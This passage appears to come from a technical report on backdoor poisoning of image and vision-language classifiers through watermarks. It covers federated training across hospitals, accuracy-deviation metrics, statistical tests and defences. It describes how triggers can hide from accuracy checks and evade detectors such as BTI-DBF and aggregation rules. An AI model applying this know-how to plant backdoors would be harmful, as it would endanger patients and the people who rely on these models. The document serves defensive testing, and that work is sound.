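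The four scripts differ in width as well as in their history in the training data. At the font size used here, seven Chinese characters would span about 210 of the image's 224 pixels, while seven Latin letters would span perhaps half that. The Chinese marks therefore cover more of the photo, which may account for part of their stronger effect, but it doesn't readily explain why they raise the scores for aprons and brooms.

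The sensitivity can pass to models built for other tasks. Bykov and colleagues kept the early layers of DenseNet-161 and trained a new last layer on a different photo collection, Caltech-256. Some of the new classes also reacted to Chinese characters. Leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the characters greatly reduced the effect. If the five hospitals started from an ImageNet network, their joint model might react to a mark because of photos that none of them had seen. A control trained from random parameters would lack this reaction, so the joint model would look poisoned by comparison.

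### Tests of newer models in 2025 and 2026

Models that can read text in images are a more complicated case because they can also interpret the words in a watermark. In *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked four such models multiple-choice questions about 100 images of text pages, charts and tables. They then added half-transparent black marks and measured each model's relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% would count as a 25% loss.

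Watermarks lowered InternVL-2.5's performance by up to 36%, with the largest drop on chart questions that have several right answers. Qwen2.5-VL's performance fell by at most 8%, and it did not fall on text pages or tables. Marks spread over five places lowered performance the most in 11 of 16 comparisons, although they covered the same total area as a single mark.

To test whether the losses came from hidden content, Xu and colleagues compared the word "MARK", the symbols "###" and a plain rectangle in the same place. Averaged over the models and types of document, the loss was 14% with the word, 13% with the symbols and 9% with the rectangle. The rectangle covers the most content, so the additional harm from the word and the symbols must have another cause, such as the model treating them as part of the document. The pattern did not hold for mPLUG-DocOwl2 on text pages, where the loss was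 16% with the rectangle and only 6% with the word, probably because the rectangle covered the lines containing the answers.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample is small. The paper gives 36% as the largest loss, but its appendix reports losses of up to 76% for mPLUG-DocOwl2 in tests with marks of different colours. Qwen2.5-VL's advantage is clearest on text pages, tables and chart questions with several right answers. On chart questions with one right answer, InternVL-2.5 lost at most 2% and Qwen2.5-VL up to 8%.

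A mark's wording can also matter for classifiers built on image-and-text models. In 2026, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, trained small classifiers for ten classes on the features of three existing models, and wrote the name of a wrong class across the test photos:

| Photos and added word | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats with the word "husky" | 42% drop | 16% drop | 0% |
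| Goldfish with the word "church" | 24% drop | 12% drop | 0% |

CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 therefore never learned to use written hints. However, these figures don't describe clean-trained models, because the researchers added the matching class name to the training photos to make the classifiers more sensitive. They also reported only pairs of class and word with a large drop. DINOv2's result is more informative because its classifier had the same opportunity to learn the shortcut and still lost nothing on these pairs.

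### Reliance on a mark comes in degrees

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras and varied how many training images had a mark. The mark was a short text in a random corner of some zebra photos. Its wording varied, but its colour and size stayed the same.

Hinns and Martens measured reliance on the watermark in two ways. They compared accuracy on unmarked and marked versions of the test photos. They also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences the answer. They divided each photo into named parts, such as the eyes, the mane and the watermark, and ranked the parts by average influence.

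The saliency ranking clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra photos were watermarked. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. Above that, the difference in accuracy between the two test sets grew from 3.6 to 50 points, but the mark's average rank changed only from about 2.3 to 1.5. A network can therefore use a mark before this is evident from its accuracy, because it is also learning what a zebra looks like. The thresholds come from one simple task and would differ for scans.

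In the most extreme case, the network classified every photo with the watermark as a zebra and every photo without it as a horse. Its accuracy was 50% on the unmarked photos, because it labeled them all horses, and 100% on the marked test set, which implies that only the zebras in that set had marks. The watermark therefore raised accuracy by 50 points even though the model had learned almost nothing about the animals. Marking only the horses would have lowered accuracy by the same amount.

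A clean-label attacker would produce the same training data, because every marked photo has a correct label, so you can't tell from the network's reaction whether somebody added the marks on purpose. Accidental marks can also be this common. Hinns and Martens cite a finding that about 20% of the horse photos in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, had a watermark. In their own experiment, a watermark rate of 20% affected the saliency ranking but had no clear effect on accuracy.

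A simple model in Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, helps explain why accuracy can stay stable while reliance grows. In this model, training gives each independent clue a weight that depends on how often it agrees with the label. If a clue agrees with a proportion $\rho$ of the labels, its weight is

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The classifier adds the weights of the clues that support the right answer and subtracts the weights of those that oppose it. Suppose the object is a 99% reliable clue, with a weight of 4.6, and a watermark agrees with the label 95% of the time, with a weight of 2.9. One misleading watermark lowers the total to 1.7, so the answer is still correct. Two independent misleading marks of this kind, such as a line of characters and a web address, lower it to −1.3, which makes the answer wrong. Training photos of cartons often have both marks, but ImageNet-W adds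 only the characters, so it may understate their combined effect.

Other shortcuts can be stronger than watermarks. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on photos in which the background, a watermark or both indicated the class, then tested them on photos with random backgrounds and watermarks. The classifiers trained with informative backgrounds did worst, and those trained with informative watermarks alone did considerably better. The watermarks varied in font, size and position, which probably made them harder to learn than a logo that always looks the same.

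### Helpful and misleading marks on chest X-rays

Hospitals often print marks on their scans. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) describes an earlier pneumonia classifier that relied on marks showing which hospital had treated the patient. The marks were predictive because some hospitals see more severely ill patients than others. The same could happen when five hospitals train a model together. If one mainly treats emergencies and prints its name on every scan, the joint model may link that name with disease, even though all the labels are correct and nobody intended it.

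Palepu and Beam studied the effect with artificial marks. They used a large set of chest X-rays labelled for five conditions, such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart, and gave each condition its own symbol. In the marked training set, about 81% of the scans had the symbols for the conditions present, 9% had the symbols for the conditions absent, and 10% had no symbols.

They made two marked versions of the 234 test scans for each condition. The helpful version had the condition's symbol on the scans of every patient with the condition, and the misleading version had it on the scans of every patient without the condition. The table shows the AUC averaged over the five conditions. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a scan with the condition than to one without it, so a value near 0 means that the model ranks almost every such pair in the wrong order.

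| Model | Unmarked scans | Helpful symbols | Misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained on unmarked scans | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Ordinary network, trained on marked scans | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, after more training on unmarked scans | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-type model, trained on unmarked scans | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| CLIP-type model, trained on marked scans | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

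The network trained on marked scans did slightly better on unmarked scans than the clean-trained network, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem. That network was always right when the symbols pointed to the correct diagnosis and almost always wrong when they pointed to the wrong one. A tester who added the symbols only to scans of patients with the condition would have concluded that the symbols improve the model.

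The clean-trained network hardly reacted to the symbols, which is the clearest evidence in these studies that an unfamiliar mark can be harmless. The symbols had a strong effect only when the training data linked them to a particular output.

More training on about 2,200 unmarked scans barely weakened the shortcut in the ordinary network. The symbols never appeared in those scans, so the training did not correct the network's reliance on them. The CLIP-type model, which had first learned to match X-rays with radiologists' reports, relied on the symbols much less. Both of its rows show results after the same additional training. Palepu and Beam think this is because the reports describe the scan in far more detail than five labels do. They acknowledge that the link between symbols and conditions was probably stronger than in real data.

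### When an unfamiliar mark does little

Papers on ownership marks provide further controls, because they usually also test an unmarked model to check that models without the mark don't react to the owner's secret inputs.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, assigned a random class to each of 100 abstract pictures and trained networks to give those answers. These networks got all 100 right. Networks trained without the pictures gave the assigned answer for 7 of them with CIFAR-10's 10 classes, 1 with CIFAR-100's 100 classes and 0 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Random guessing would get about 10, 1 and 0.1 right, so these results are consistent with chance.

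However, this result is weak evidence of how a model responds to a logo on a scan. The abstract pictures contain no object that a mark could hide. Each picture also has its own random class, so the test could not have detected a general shift in the model's predictions towards one class.

*ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the attack because all its marked images share one target class. Its mark is a form of compression that splits an image into small blocks, discards fine detail that people hardly notice and reassembles the picture. Because this removes information and adds no visible pattern, it isn't strictly a watermark. Networks trained without the mark gave the target class for 2.32% of these images with traffic signs, 9.48% with CIFAR-10, 1.03% with CIFAR-100 and 0.96% with faces. The traffic-sign set has 43 classes, so choosing evenly among them would give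 2.33%. The rates differ mainly because the datasets have different numbers of classes, and they don't suggest that the compression favours the target class.

A model with a low accidental trigger rate can still lose accuracy on watermarked inputs. On ImageNet-W, CLIP lost 4.4 points of accuracy even though its average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.01 points. ComMark's table gives the share of images that the unmarked networks assigned to the target class, but not the share they classified correctly. The compression could therefore have caused many errors in other classes without affecting these figures.

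Published tests of how provenance marks affect ordinary classifiers are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from the ComMark controls, which also involve a change that people barely notice. They suggest that an unfamiliar mark of this kind doesn't shift predictions toward one class. The carton case is a reason for some caution, because if one class in a training set contained many more AI-generated images than the others, a model could learn to use their provenance mark as a shortcut without anyone noticing.

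### Ownership marks as a source of false alarms

A model with an ownership mark can react to a test in the same way as a poisoned one. One of the older schemes that Yang and colleagues compare with ComMark writes a word such as "TEST" on ordinary images and trains the model to give them all the same class. Across the four datasets, the marked models gave that class to 99.29% to 99.99% of the marked images, and their clean accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower than that of the unmarked networks. An attacker using the word as a trigger would want similar results.

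A high success rate therefore shows that the model has learned to respond to a mark, but not who trained it to do so or why. The tester would need to ask whether one of the hospitals or the supplier of their initial network had added an ownership mark.

ComMark could cause a false alarm. A model with this mark assigns suitably compressed images to the target class in 99.71% to 100% of cases. If the tester's software compressed the scans in a similar way when saving them with the logo, the model might assign them to the target class because of the compression, and the tester would wrongly attribute the result to the logo. Testing the same scans saved the same way but without the logo would reveal the mistake. Yang and colleagues trained their models to ignore several other kinds of compression, which reduces this risk.

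Ownership marks can also survive further training. After Adi and colleagues continued to train a marked ImageNet network on ImageNet, it still gave the owner's answer for all 100 abstract pictures. After they retrained it for CIFAR-10, it did so for only 24%, measured with the original output layer restored because the new one had different classes. Hospitals that start from a marked public network and replace its last layer might therefore inherit features that respond to the mark, but the joint model would not necessarily give a fixed answer when those features respond.

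## Drop from clean accuracy as a measure of resilience

Accuracy deviation is how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses when a tester adds a watermark to the test inputs. Models trained without the attack also lose accuracy, so a tester needs to compare against one of them to separate the effect of the watermark from that of the poisoning.

### Four measurements

The tester measures the accuracy of both models, with and without the watermark, on the same test images:

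| Model | Unmarked images | Watermarked images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | $A_0$ | $A_0^w$ |
| Poisoned | $A_1$ | $A_1^w$ |

The accuracy deviation of each model is the difference between the two numbers in its row:

$$D_0 = A_0 - A_0^w \qquad\qquad D_1 = A_1 - A_1^w$$

$D_0$ measures how well a model tolerates the watermark when nobody has attacked it. $D_1$ combines this ordinary weakness with the effect of the backdoor. Only the excess deviation measures what the attack added:

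$$E = D_1 - D_0 = (A_0^w - A_1^w) - (A_0 - A_1)$$

The right-hand side is the drop in accuracy that the attack causes on watermarked images minus the drop it causes on unmarked ones. An attack that lowered both accuracies equally would have an excess of zero, so the excess is meaningful only alongside the clean accuracies.

The relative deviation, $D/A$, is the share of clean accuracy that a model loses. It is useful for comparing models whose clean accuracies differ. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a toolkit for testing backdoor attacks and defences, the same type of network reaches 93.65% on CIFAR-10 but only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The Tiny ImageNet model can therefore lose at most 57.81 points, even if it misclassifies every marked image.

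Backdoor research has no standard definition of accuracy deviation or excess deviation. The formulas above are simple combinations of accuracies that many papers report.

### A worked example

Suppose the test set has 10,000 images in ten classes of equal size, and the tester gets these results:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Watermarked accuracy | Deviation | Relative deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
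| Clean-trained | 92% | 89% | 3 points | 3.3% |
| Poisoned | 91.5% | 14% | 77.5 points | 84.7% |

The excess deviation is 74.5 points. The clean accuracies differ by only half a point, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the attack.

An accuracy of 14% is compatible with an attack success rate of 95%. Of the 10,000 images, 1,000 belong to the target class, and the model gets all of them right because the backdoor pushes it towards the correct answer. The backdoor sends 8,550 of the other 9,000 images to the target class. The remaining 450 escape, and the model classifies 400 of them correctly. That makes 1,400 right answers. In general,

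$$A_1^w = \pi r + (1-\pi)(1-\text{ASR})\,q$$

where $\pi$ is the target class's share of the test set, $r$ is the model's accuracy on marked images of that class, and $q$ is its accuracy on the images that escape. Here this gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.89 = 0.14.

The attack success rate can't be calculated from the accuracy alone. An accuracy of 14% could also come from a mark that covers most of each image and makes the model's predictions almost random across the ten classes. The attack success rate would then be about 10%.

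*BackdoorBench* states that attack success rate and accuracy on triggered images can't add up to more than 100%. In the example they add up to 109% because the accuracy includes the 1,000 target-class images, which the success rate leaves out. The limit holds if both rates use only the other 9,000 images, where accuracy is 4.4% and the sum is 99.4%. Comparing results across papers therefore requires knowing which images each rate covers.

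### Similar measures under other names

Backdoor studies such as *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) usually report clean accuracy and attack success rate, but not the share of marked inputs that the model still gets right.

Some studies of defences do measure that share, under several names. It is "robust accuracy" in *BackdoorBench* and "poisoned sample accuracy" in *BDFirewall* (2025). Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, call it "recovery accuracy" and define a ratio that closely resembles the relative deviation:

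$$\text{RDR} = \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}} - \text{RA}_{\text{post}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{pre}}}$$

The recovery difference ratio compares clean accuracy before a defence with accuracy on marked images after it. If the defence changed nothing, the ratio would equal the poisoned model's relative deviation.

Zaigrajew and colleagues report the plain difference as "degradation accuracy drop". They use it to choose pairs of image class and watermark for later experiments, not to rate a model's resilience.

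Federated learning has a similar-sounding measure called "attack impact", but it compares different quantities. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) and *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) define it as the shared model's highest accuracy in any round without an attack, minus its highest accuracy in any round under attack. Both accuracies are measured on ordinary test inputs, so attack impact is roughly $A_0 - A_1$ in the notation above. It suits attacks meant to reduce the whole model's accuracy. In the worked example, though, it would be only half a point, while the backdoor works 95% of the time.

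Reporting watermarked accuracy from its best round would be a poor choice, because that round would probably come before the backdoor had formed. *AGRAMPLIFIER* (2023) instead averages the loss of accuracy over a range of rounds, and uses attack success rate for attacks with a target class.

"Resilience" can also mean resistance to adversarial examples. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) bases its resilience score on how often such examples fool a model, so a high score is not evidence that the model is robust to a logo.

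### All four numbers in one study of joint training

*Analyzing the Robustness of Decentralized Horizontal and Vertical Federated Learning Architectures* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to the comparison described here. It reports all four accuracies for jointly trained models but doesn't give the difference a name.

Seven participants trained a handwritten-digit classifier in two ways, both without a central server. In HoriChain, each participant had different images, and the participants passed one model around and trained it in turn. In VertiComb, each participant had different rows of pixels from the same images. Each participant ran its rows through its own part of the network and sent the result to one participant, who held the labels and the rest of the network. This setup, called vertical federated learning, would suit hospitals that hold different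 kinds of records about the same patients.

One participant, the attacker, added white strips to both ends of four rows of pixels in some of its images and changed their labels to the target class. In VertiComb, the attacker had to be the participant with the labels. The table gives the accuracies averaged over three training runs and the deviations calculated from them.

| Attacker's images poisoned | HoriChain: clean / watermarked | HoriChain: deviation (excess) | VertiComb: clean / watermarked | VertiComb: deviation (excess) |
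|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 96.2% / 77.2% | 19.0 | 95.4% / 89.1% | 6.3 |
| 0.5% | 95.1% / 21.1% | 74.0 (55.0) | 84.6% / about 0% | 84.6 (78.3) |
| 1% | 94.9% / about 0% | 94.9 (75.9) | 93.2% / about 0% | 93.2 (86.9) |
| 10% | 95.8% / about 0% | 95.8 (76.8) | 94.9% / about 0% | 94.9 (88.6) |
| 25% | 95.5% / about 0% | 95.5 (76.5) | 91.2% / about 0% | 91.2 (84.9) |

Although VertiComb tolerated the strips much better than HoriChain without poison, it resisted the attack less well. With 0.5% poison, VertiComb got almost no marked images right, while HoriChain still got about a fifth right.

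Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues conclude that HoriChain is the more robust design, but the attackers probably didn't use equal amounts of poison. At 0.5%, a HoriChain participant would poison about 24 of its roughly 4,800 training images, while a VertiComb participant, which had rows from all 33,600 training images, would poison about 168. The strips were also in different rows in the two designs, which could have affected the 6.3- and 19.0-point results. The study is therefore better evidence that tolerance and resistance can diverge than that HoriChain is harder to poison.

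The excess deviation can't rank two models when watermarked accuracy has reached its minimum in both, as it has in the rows for 1% and above. HoriChain and VertiComb both failed on practically every marked image in those rows. HoriChain's excess is still 8 to 12 points lower, because its control had already lost 19 points to the strips, which left less accuracy for the attack to destroy.

VertiComb's deviation is also smaller at 0.5% poison than at 1%, although its watermarked accuracy is about zero at both doses. The deviation is smaller because clean accuracy fell to 84.6% at the lower dose. The relative deviation is about 100% in both cases.

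An accuracy of about zero is a little odd, because the ten digits are about equally common and a model that gave the target digit for every marked image should be right about 10% of the time. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues probably left images of the target digit out of the marked test, but they don't mention doing so.

### Why tolerance doesn't predict resistance

The linear classifier that Peinemann and colleagues analysed helps explain how a model can tolerate a mark and still be easy to poison. If no clean training example has any component in the direction of the mark, training on clean data leaves the weights in that direction at zero. Adding the mark to a test input then doesn't change the output, so the clean-trained model's deviation is exactly zero.

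This is also the easiest case for the attacker, because no clean example weakens the link between the mark and the label. In this model, a mark is an ideal trigger if a classifier trained on clean data ignores it completely.

The relationship is less regular in deep networks, and there is no reason to expect that tolerant models are always easier to poison. $D_0$ depends on what a model has already learned about a mark, whereas resistance to poisoning depends on how readily the model would learn something new. To measure resistance, a tester has to poison copies of the model with increasing numbers of examples and record how many it takes for the backdoor to appear.

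### Working backdoors with a small deviation

A backdoored model still classifies watermarked images from the target class correctly, so watermarked accuracy can't fall below that class's share of the test set. With ten equal classes this floor is 10%, but for hospitals it could be far higher. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test scans show a tumour, and the joint model classifies 940 scans correctly. When the logo is added, the model labels every scan "clear", which is correct for 950 of them. Accuracy rises from 94% to 95%, so the deviation is −1 point even though the model misses every tumour.

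Excluding target-class images from both accuracies removes the floor. The attack success rate already excludes them, and here it would be 100%. It also needs a control, because some triggers work on clean-trained models. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), the highest success rate was 45.65% on a clean model and 98.98% on a backdoored one, and the paper treats the gap between the models as the evidence of a backdoor. By analogy with the excess deviation, a tester can subtract the accidental trigger rate from the attack success rate.

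Some of the images that end up in the target class would have gone there even without the mark. *DHBE* (2023), a method for removing backdoors, excludes these ordinary mistakes by calculating the success rate only on images that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added.

A backdoor may also affect just one class. In a test set with 100 equally sized classes, such an attack can't lower accuracy by more than one point. *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) reports a similar case without a watermark. Two participants relabelled images of one class as another, and the shared model's overall accuracy fell by 0.06 points. The drop was too small to meet the experimenters' accuracy threshold for an effective attack, but they could see the attack in the confusion matrix, which counts the model's answers for each true class.

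Reporting results for each class solves this problem. *GShield* (2025) uses "source class recall", the share of images from the attacked class that the model still classifies correctly. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) reports separate accuracies for the targeted classes, the unaffected classes and all classes together. A tester who doesn't know which class the attacker chose has to calculate the deviation for every class. With 10,000 images in 100 classes, each result comes from only 100 images, so a few classes will have large deviations by chance.

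At the extreme, the attack of Shafahi and colleagues changes a model's answer for one chosen image, which changes accuracy on 10,000 images by only 0.01 percentage points. Qiu notes that such attacks also evade Reject on Negative Impact, a defence that discards training examples that noticeably lower accuracy. A tester with a single finished model can only check its answers on the images that matter most, preferably comparing them with those of several clean-trained models, because even clean-trained models give different answers for some images.

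A test can also miss a backdoor if it uses the wrong watermark. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition model reacted only to its own trigger, so a tester who tried a different logo could find a small drop from clean accuracy and wrongly conclude that the model was safe. The measured drop therefore applies only to the mark, opacity and position tested, and should be reported with all three.

### Gains that hide losses

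A watermark can make some of a model's wrong answers right. If it changes 500 answers from right to wrong and another 500 from wrong to right, the drop from clean accuracy is zero even though 1,000 answers have changed.

Research on compressed language models illustrates this effect. Compression makes a model smaller, for example by storing its parameters with less precision, and developers often check the result by comparing accuracy before and after. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that even when accuracy stays about the same, some answers change from correct to incorrect and others from incorrect to correct. They call these changes "flips" and recommend reporting their percentage.

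*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had identical accuracy. In half of those 145, at least 7.2% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right, about a third of the total. The test's small size partly explains this result, because gains and losses are more likely to be equal by chance when there are few questions.

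Compression changes the model and a watermark changes the input, but the arithmetic is the same. The remedy is to report gains and losses separately, or to count every changed prediction:

$$F = \Pr\big[f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x)\big]$$

*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* uses one minus this quantity as its "reliability" score, with random noise in place of the watermark. The quantity includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy ignores. It also needs no true labels, so hospitals could calculate it on scans that no radiologist has read.

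Some predictions may change for reasons unrelated to the watermark. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), another study of compression, measures this "noise floor" by running the uncompressed model again with the inputs grouped and ordered differently. A tester can measure a similar baseline for watermarks by saving the images without adding the mark and counting the predictions that change.

Gains in accuracy can also outweigh losses. Hinns and Martens's most extreme horse-and-zebra model, which relied entirely on the mark, had a deviation of −50 points. A negative deviation may therefore mean that the model does not use the object at all, so it does not prove resilience. The tester can check for this by adding the mark to images of every class and examining the results for each class separately.

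### How precise a measured deviation is

Return to the clean-trained model in the worked example, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. Suppose the watermark turned 450 right answers wrong and 150 wrong answers right. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $n$ images, the deviation and its standard error are

$$D = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The deviation is 300/10,000, or 3 points. The standard error is $\sqrt{591}/10{,}000$, or 0.24 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.5 points either way.

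This calculation is paired, meaning it compares each image with its own marked copy. If the tester treated the two accuracies as results from different sets of images, the margin would be 0.8 points. Pairing gives a smaller margin because most images are equally easy or hard with and without the mark, so differences in difficulty between images cancel out. Test size affects the margin more than pairing does. With 1,000 images and the same proportions of losses and gains, the paired margin would be 1.5 points, half the deviation.

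McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether a deviation could be due to chance. If the mark had no overall effect on accuracy, losses and gains would be about equally likely, and a split of 450 to 150 would be extremely improbable. In the compression case, with 34 losses and 34 gains, the p-value is 1. The test correctly finds no evidence of a change in accuracy, but it does not measure how many answers changed, which was 68 in this case.

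A paired bootstrap can estimate the margin of error for the excess deviation, which combines four results for each image. The tester draws 10,000 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, keeps each image's four results together and recalculates the excess. The tester does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the resulting values form the interval. In the worked example, if the poisoned model lost 7,850 right answers and gained 100, and the two models' changes were unrelated, the margin of error for the excess of 74.5 points would be about 1 point.

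A paired test can also detect a shift that changes no answers. In *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023) use one to try to prove that somebody trained a model on a dataset with an ownership mark. They compare the probability of the target class for each input with and without the trigger, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the increases outrank the decreases. The test can detect a weak backdoor that accuracy misses. With enough images, however, it will also detect tiny shifts that never affect an answer, and a clean-trained model may have such shifts too.

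These margins cover only the choice of test images, and a second model trained in the same way might have a quite different deviation. For the unpoisoned HoriChain model, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues report a watermarked accuracy of 77.2% plus or minus 4.3 points over three training runs, a much wider spread than the half-point margin above. *BackdoorBench* also reports that attack results often vary widely when researchers repeat an experiment with a different random set of poisoned images. Comparing two training methods therefore requires several clean-trained and several poisoned models for each method, since a larger test set can't reduce the variation between training runs.

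## Testing a jointly trained model, before and after a defence

The five hospitals can find out how vulnerable their joint training is by rehearsing the attack. One hospital plays the attacker, using a logo that everyone knows, and the tester compares the resulting model with a control trained without the logo. The rehearsal shows how much poisoned data the set-up tolerates and whether a planned defence works, but it can't show whether a real employee has poisoned the final model.

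### Two training runs that differ only in the poison

The tester trains the attacked model and a control with the same network, starting parameters, division of scans among the hospitals, training settings, participants in each round and random seeds. The control also uses the same data, except that the unaltered original replaces each poisoned scan. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) calls such a control a twin. Leaving the attacker out of the control would also remove the attacker's clean data, which was the weakness of the control in the sunglasses experiment.

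Even a few poisoned images can spoil a control model. The *BackdoorBench* software does not allow training without poison, so Xu and colleagues trained their control models with at most ten poisoned images. When ten images carried a blended trigger, the trigger worked on 11% to 16% of test images, compared with 2% to 3% for models trained without that trigger.

A different training schedule can also distort the comparison. In *BackdoorBench*, the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, normally falls during training. For three attacks, a settings file scheduled the first reduction for after training ended, so the rate never fell. When Xu and colleagues tried both schedules on their twins, clean accuracy differed by more than 2.5 points. If a control used the wrong schedule, that difference would look like an effect of the poison.

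### Marked copies and control marks

Next, the tester takes held-out scans with known labels and makes many marked copies of each. The copies need to vary in pattern, position and opacity, because a backdoor may respond to one combination but not another. Two logos, three positions and five opacities give 30 combinations. The tester adds each mark to the original image before the software rescales the pixel values. The tester saves the marked and unmarked copies in the same way.

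Each logo also needs a harmless control mark of equal strength. Equal opacity isn't enough, because a white logo changes a dark scan more than a grey one does. Blending changes pixel $j$ by $a(k_j - x_j)$, so a reasonable measure of strength over $d$ pixels is

$$s = a\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(k_j - x_j)^2}$$

If the control pattern differs from the scan half as much as the logo does, it needs twice the opacity to change the image as much. A simple control is the logo with its pixels shuffled, which keeps the colours and area but destroys the shape. If the shuffled logo lowers accuracy by 4 points and the real one lowers it by 60, the model is reacting to the logo's shape. Shuffling also creates a finer texture, so a plain rectangle is a useful second control.

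For every combination, the tester should report the accuracy for each class and the attack success rate. An average could hide the backdoor. For example, a logo that works on 90% of scans in 2 of the 30 combinations, and on none in the rest, has an average success rate of only 6%. Picking out the worst combination could instead suggest a backdoor that isn't there, because 30 tests at the 5% level would produce one or two apparent effects by chance alone. Xu and colleagues handle this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

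### Several rounds and several seeds

The tester repeats these measurements during the attack, at its end and after the attacker has left, because a single measurement near the end of the attack could make an unsafe model look safe. *BackFed* reports both the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the highest rate in any round, which can differ widely. One of its tests used a combination rule called RLR, which reverses changes that it treats as malicious. Under this rule, the fixed patch averaged a success rate of 11.3% on CIFAR-10, but it peaked at 100% and stayed above 50% for 97 rounds after the attack.

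The whole comparison, including the choice of poisoned scans, both training runs and any defence, then needs repeating with new seeds. Xu and colleagues did this eleven times for their main results. They also found that giving the attacked model and its twin the same seed did not narrow the margin of error, because two such runs still end in different models. With five seeds, six measurement rounds and 1,000 scans, the 30 combinations require 1.8 million predictions from the two sets of models, which is usually much less work than the ten training runs.

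### Testing without the participants' data or the trigger

The server in federated learning has no scans to mark, so each hospital can blend the marks into its own held-out scans, run the joint model and send back only the counts. The consortium should keep each hospital's counts separate, because the backdoor may work much better on some hospitals' patients than on others'. Separate counts also limit the damage if the attacker's hospital reports false results.

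The final joint model has no exact clean counterpart to compare it with, because nobody knows which scans, if any, are poisoned. Xu and colleagues instead used an independently trained clean model, with the same architecture and training recipe, to estimate how much defences reduce performance. Where a defence gave similar results across seeds, using this substitute changed the estimate by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. Hospitals would need data they trust to train such a model, perhaps a public collection, and any difference between those scans and their own could bias the comparison.

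If the trigger is unknown, the tester can search for it. For each class, software computes a pattern that makes the model assign images of other classes to that class. If the pattern is unusually easy to find, that suggests a backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports results for one such detector, BTI-DBF, on Tiny ImageNet. In one setting, BTI-DBF detected all the models with a blended trigger, but only 24% of those with a small patch and 12% of those with a warping trigger. It also wrongly flagged 32% of the clean models, so an alarm from this detector would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

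Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) explain in *MARS* that this search is harder for a federated server because the search needs images similar to the participants' own, has to run once for every class, and may reconstruct a complex trigger badly. A consortium that pools its data can also use the method that Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) present in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*. They train a model on the suspect data, identify the poisoned class, extract the harmful part of the trigger and use it to find the poisoned examples.

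### Limits on updates, medians and trimmed means

The simplest defences in federated learning change how the server combines updates. In the worked example of dilution, the attacker's update of +1 and nine honest updates of −0.05 averaged +0.055. Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit to that limit. With a limit of 0.2, the average becomes −0.025. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Both give −0.05 here, so the attacker's update has no effect.

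Honest updates normally differ much more than this. Suppose the nine honest values are −1.4, −0.9, −0.6, −0.2, −0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Their mean is still −0.05, but the attacker's +1 is no longer extreme. The trimmed mean drops −1.4 and 1.5 but keeps the attacker's value. It comes to 0.056, almost the same as the plain average. The median is 0.025.

Krum, another rule, keeps only the update with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours and discards all the others. *BackFed* tested these rules against a fixed patch, both with attackers who poison whenever the server selects them and with attackers who all send enlarged updates in one round:

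| Rule | CIFAR-10: repeated attack | CIFAR-10: single round | Handwriting: repeated attack | Handwriting: single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 65.2% | 87.6% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
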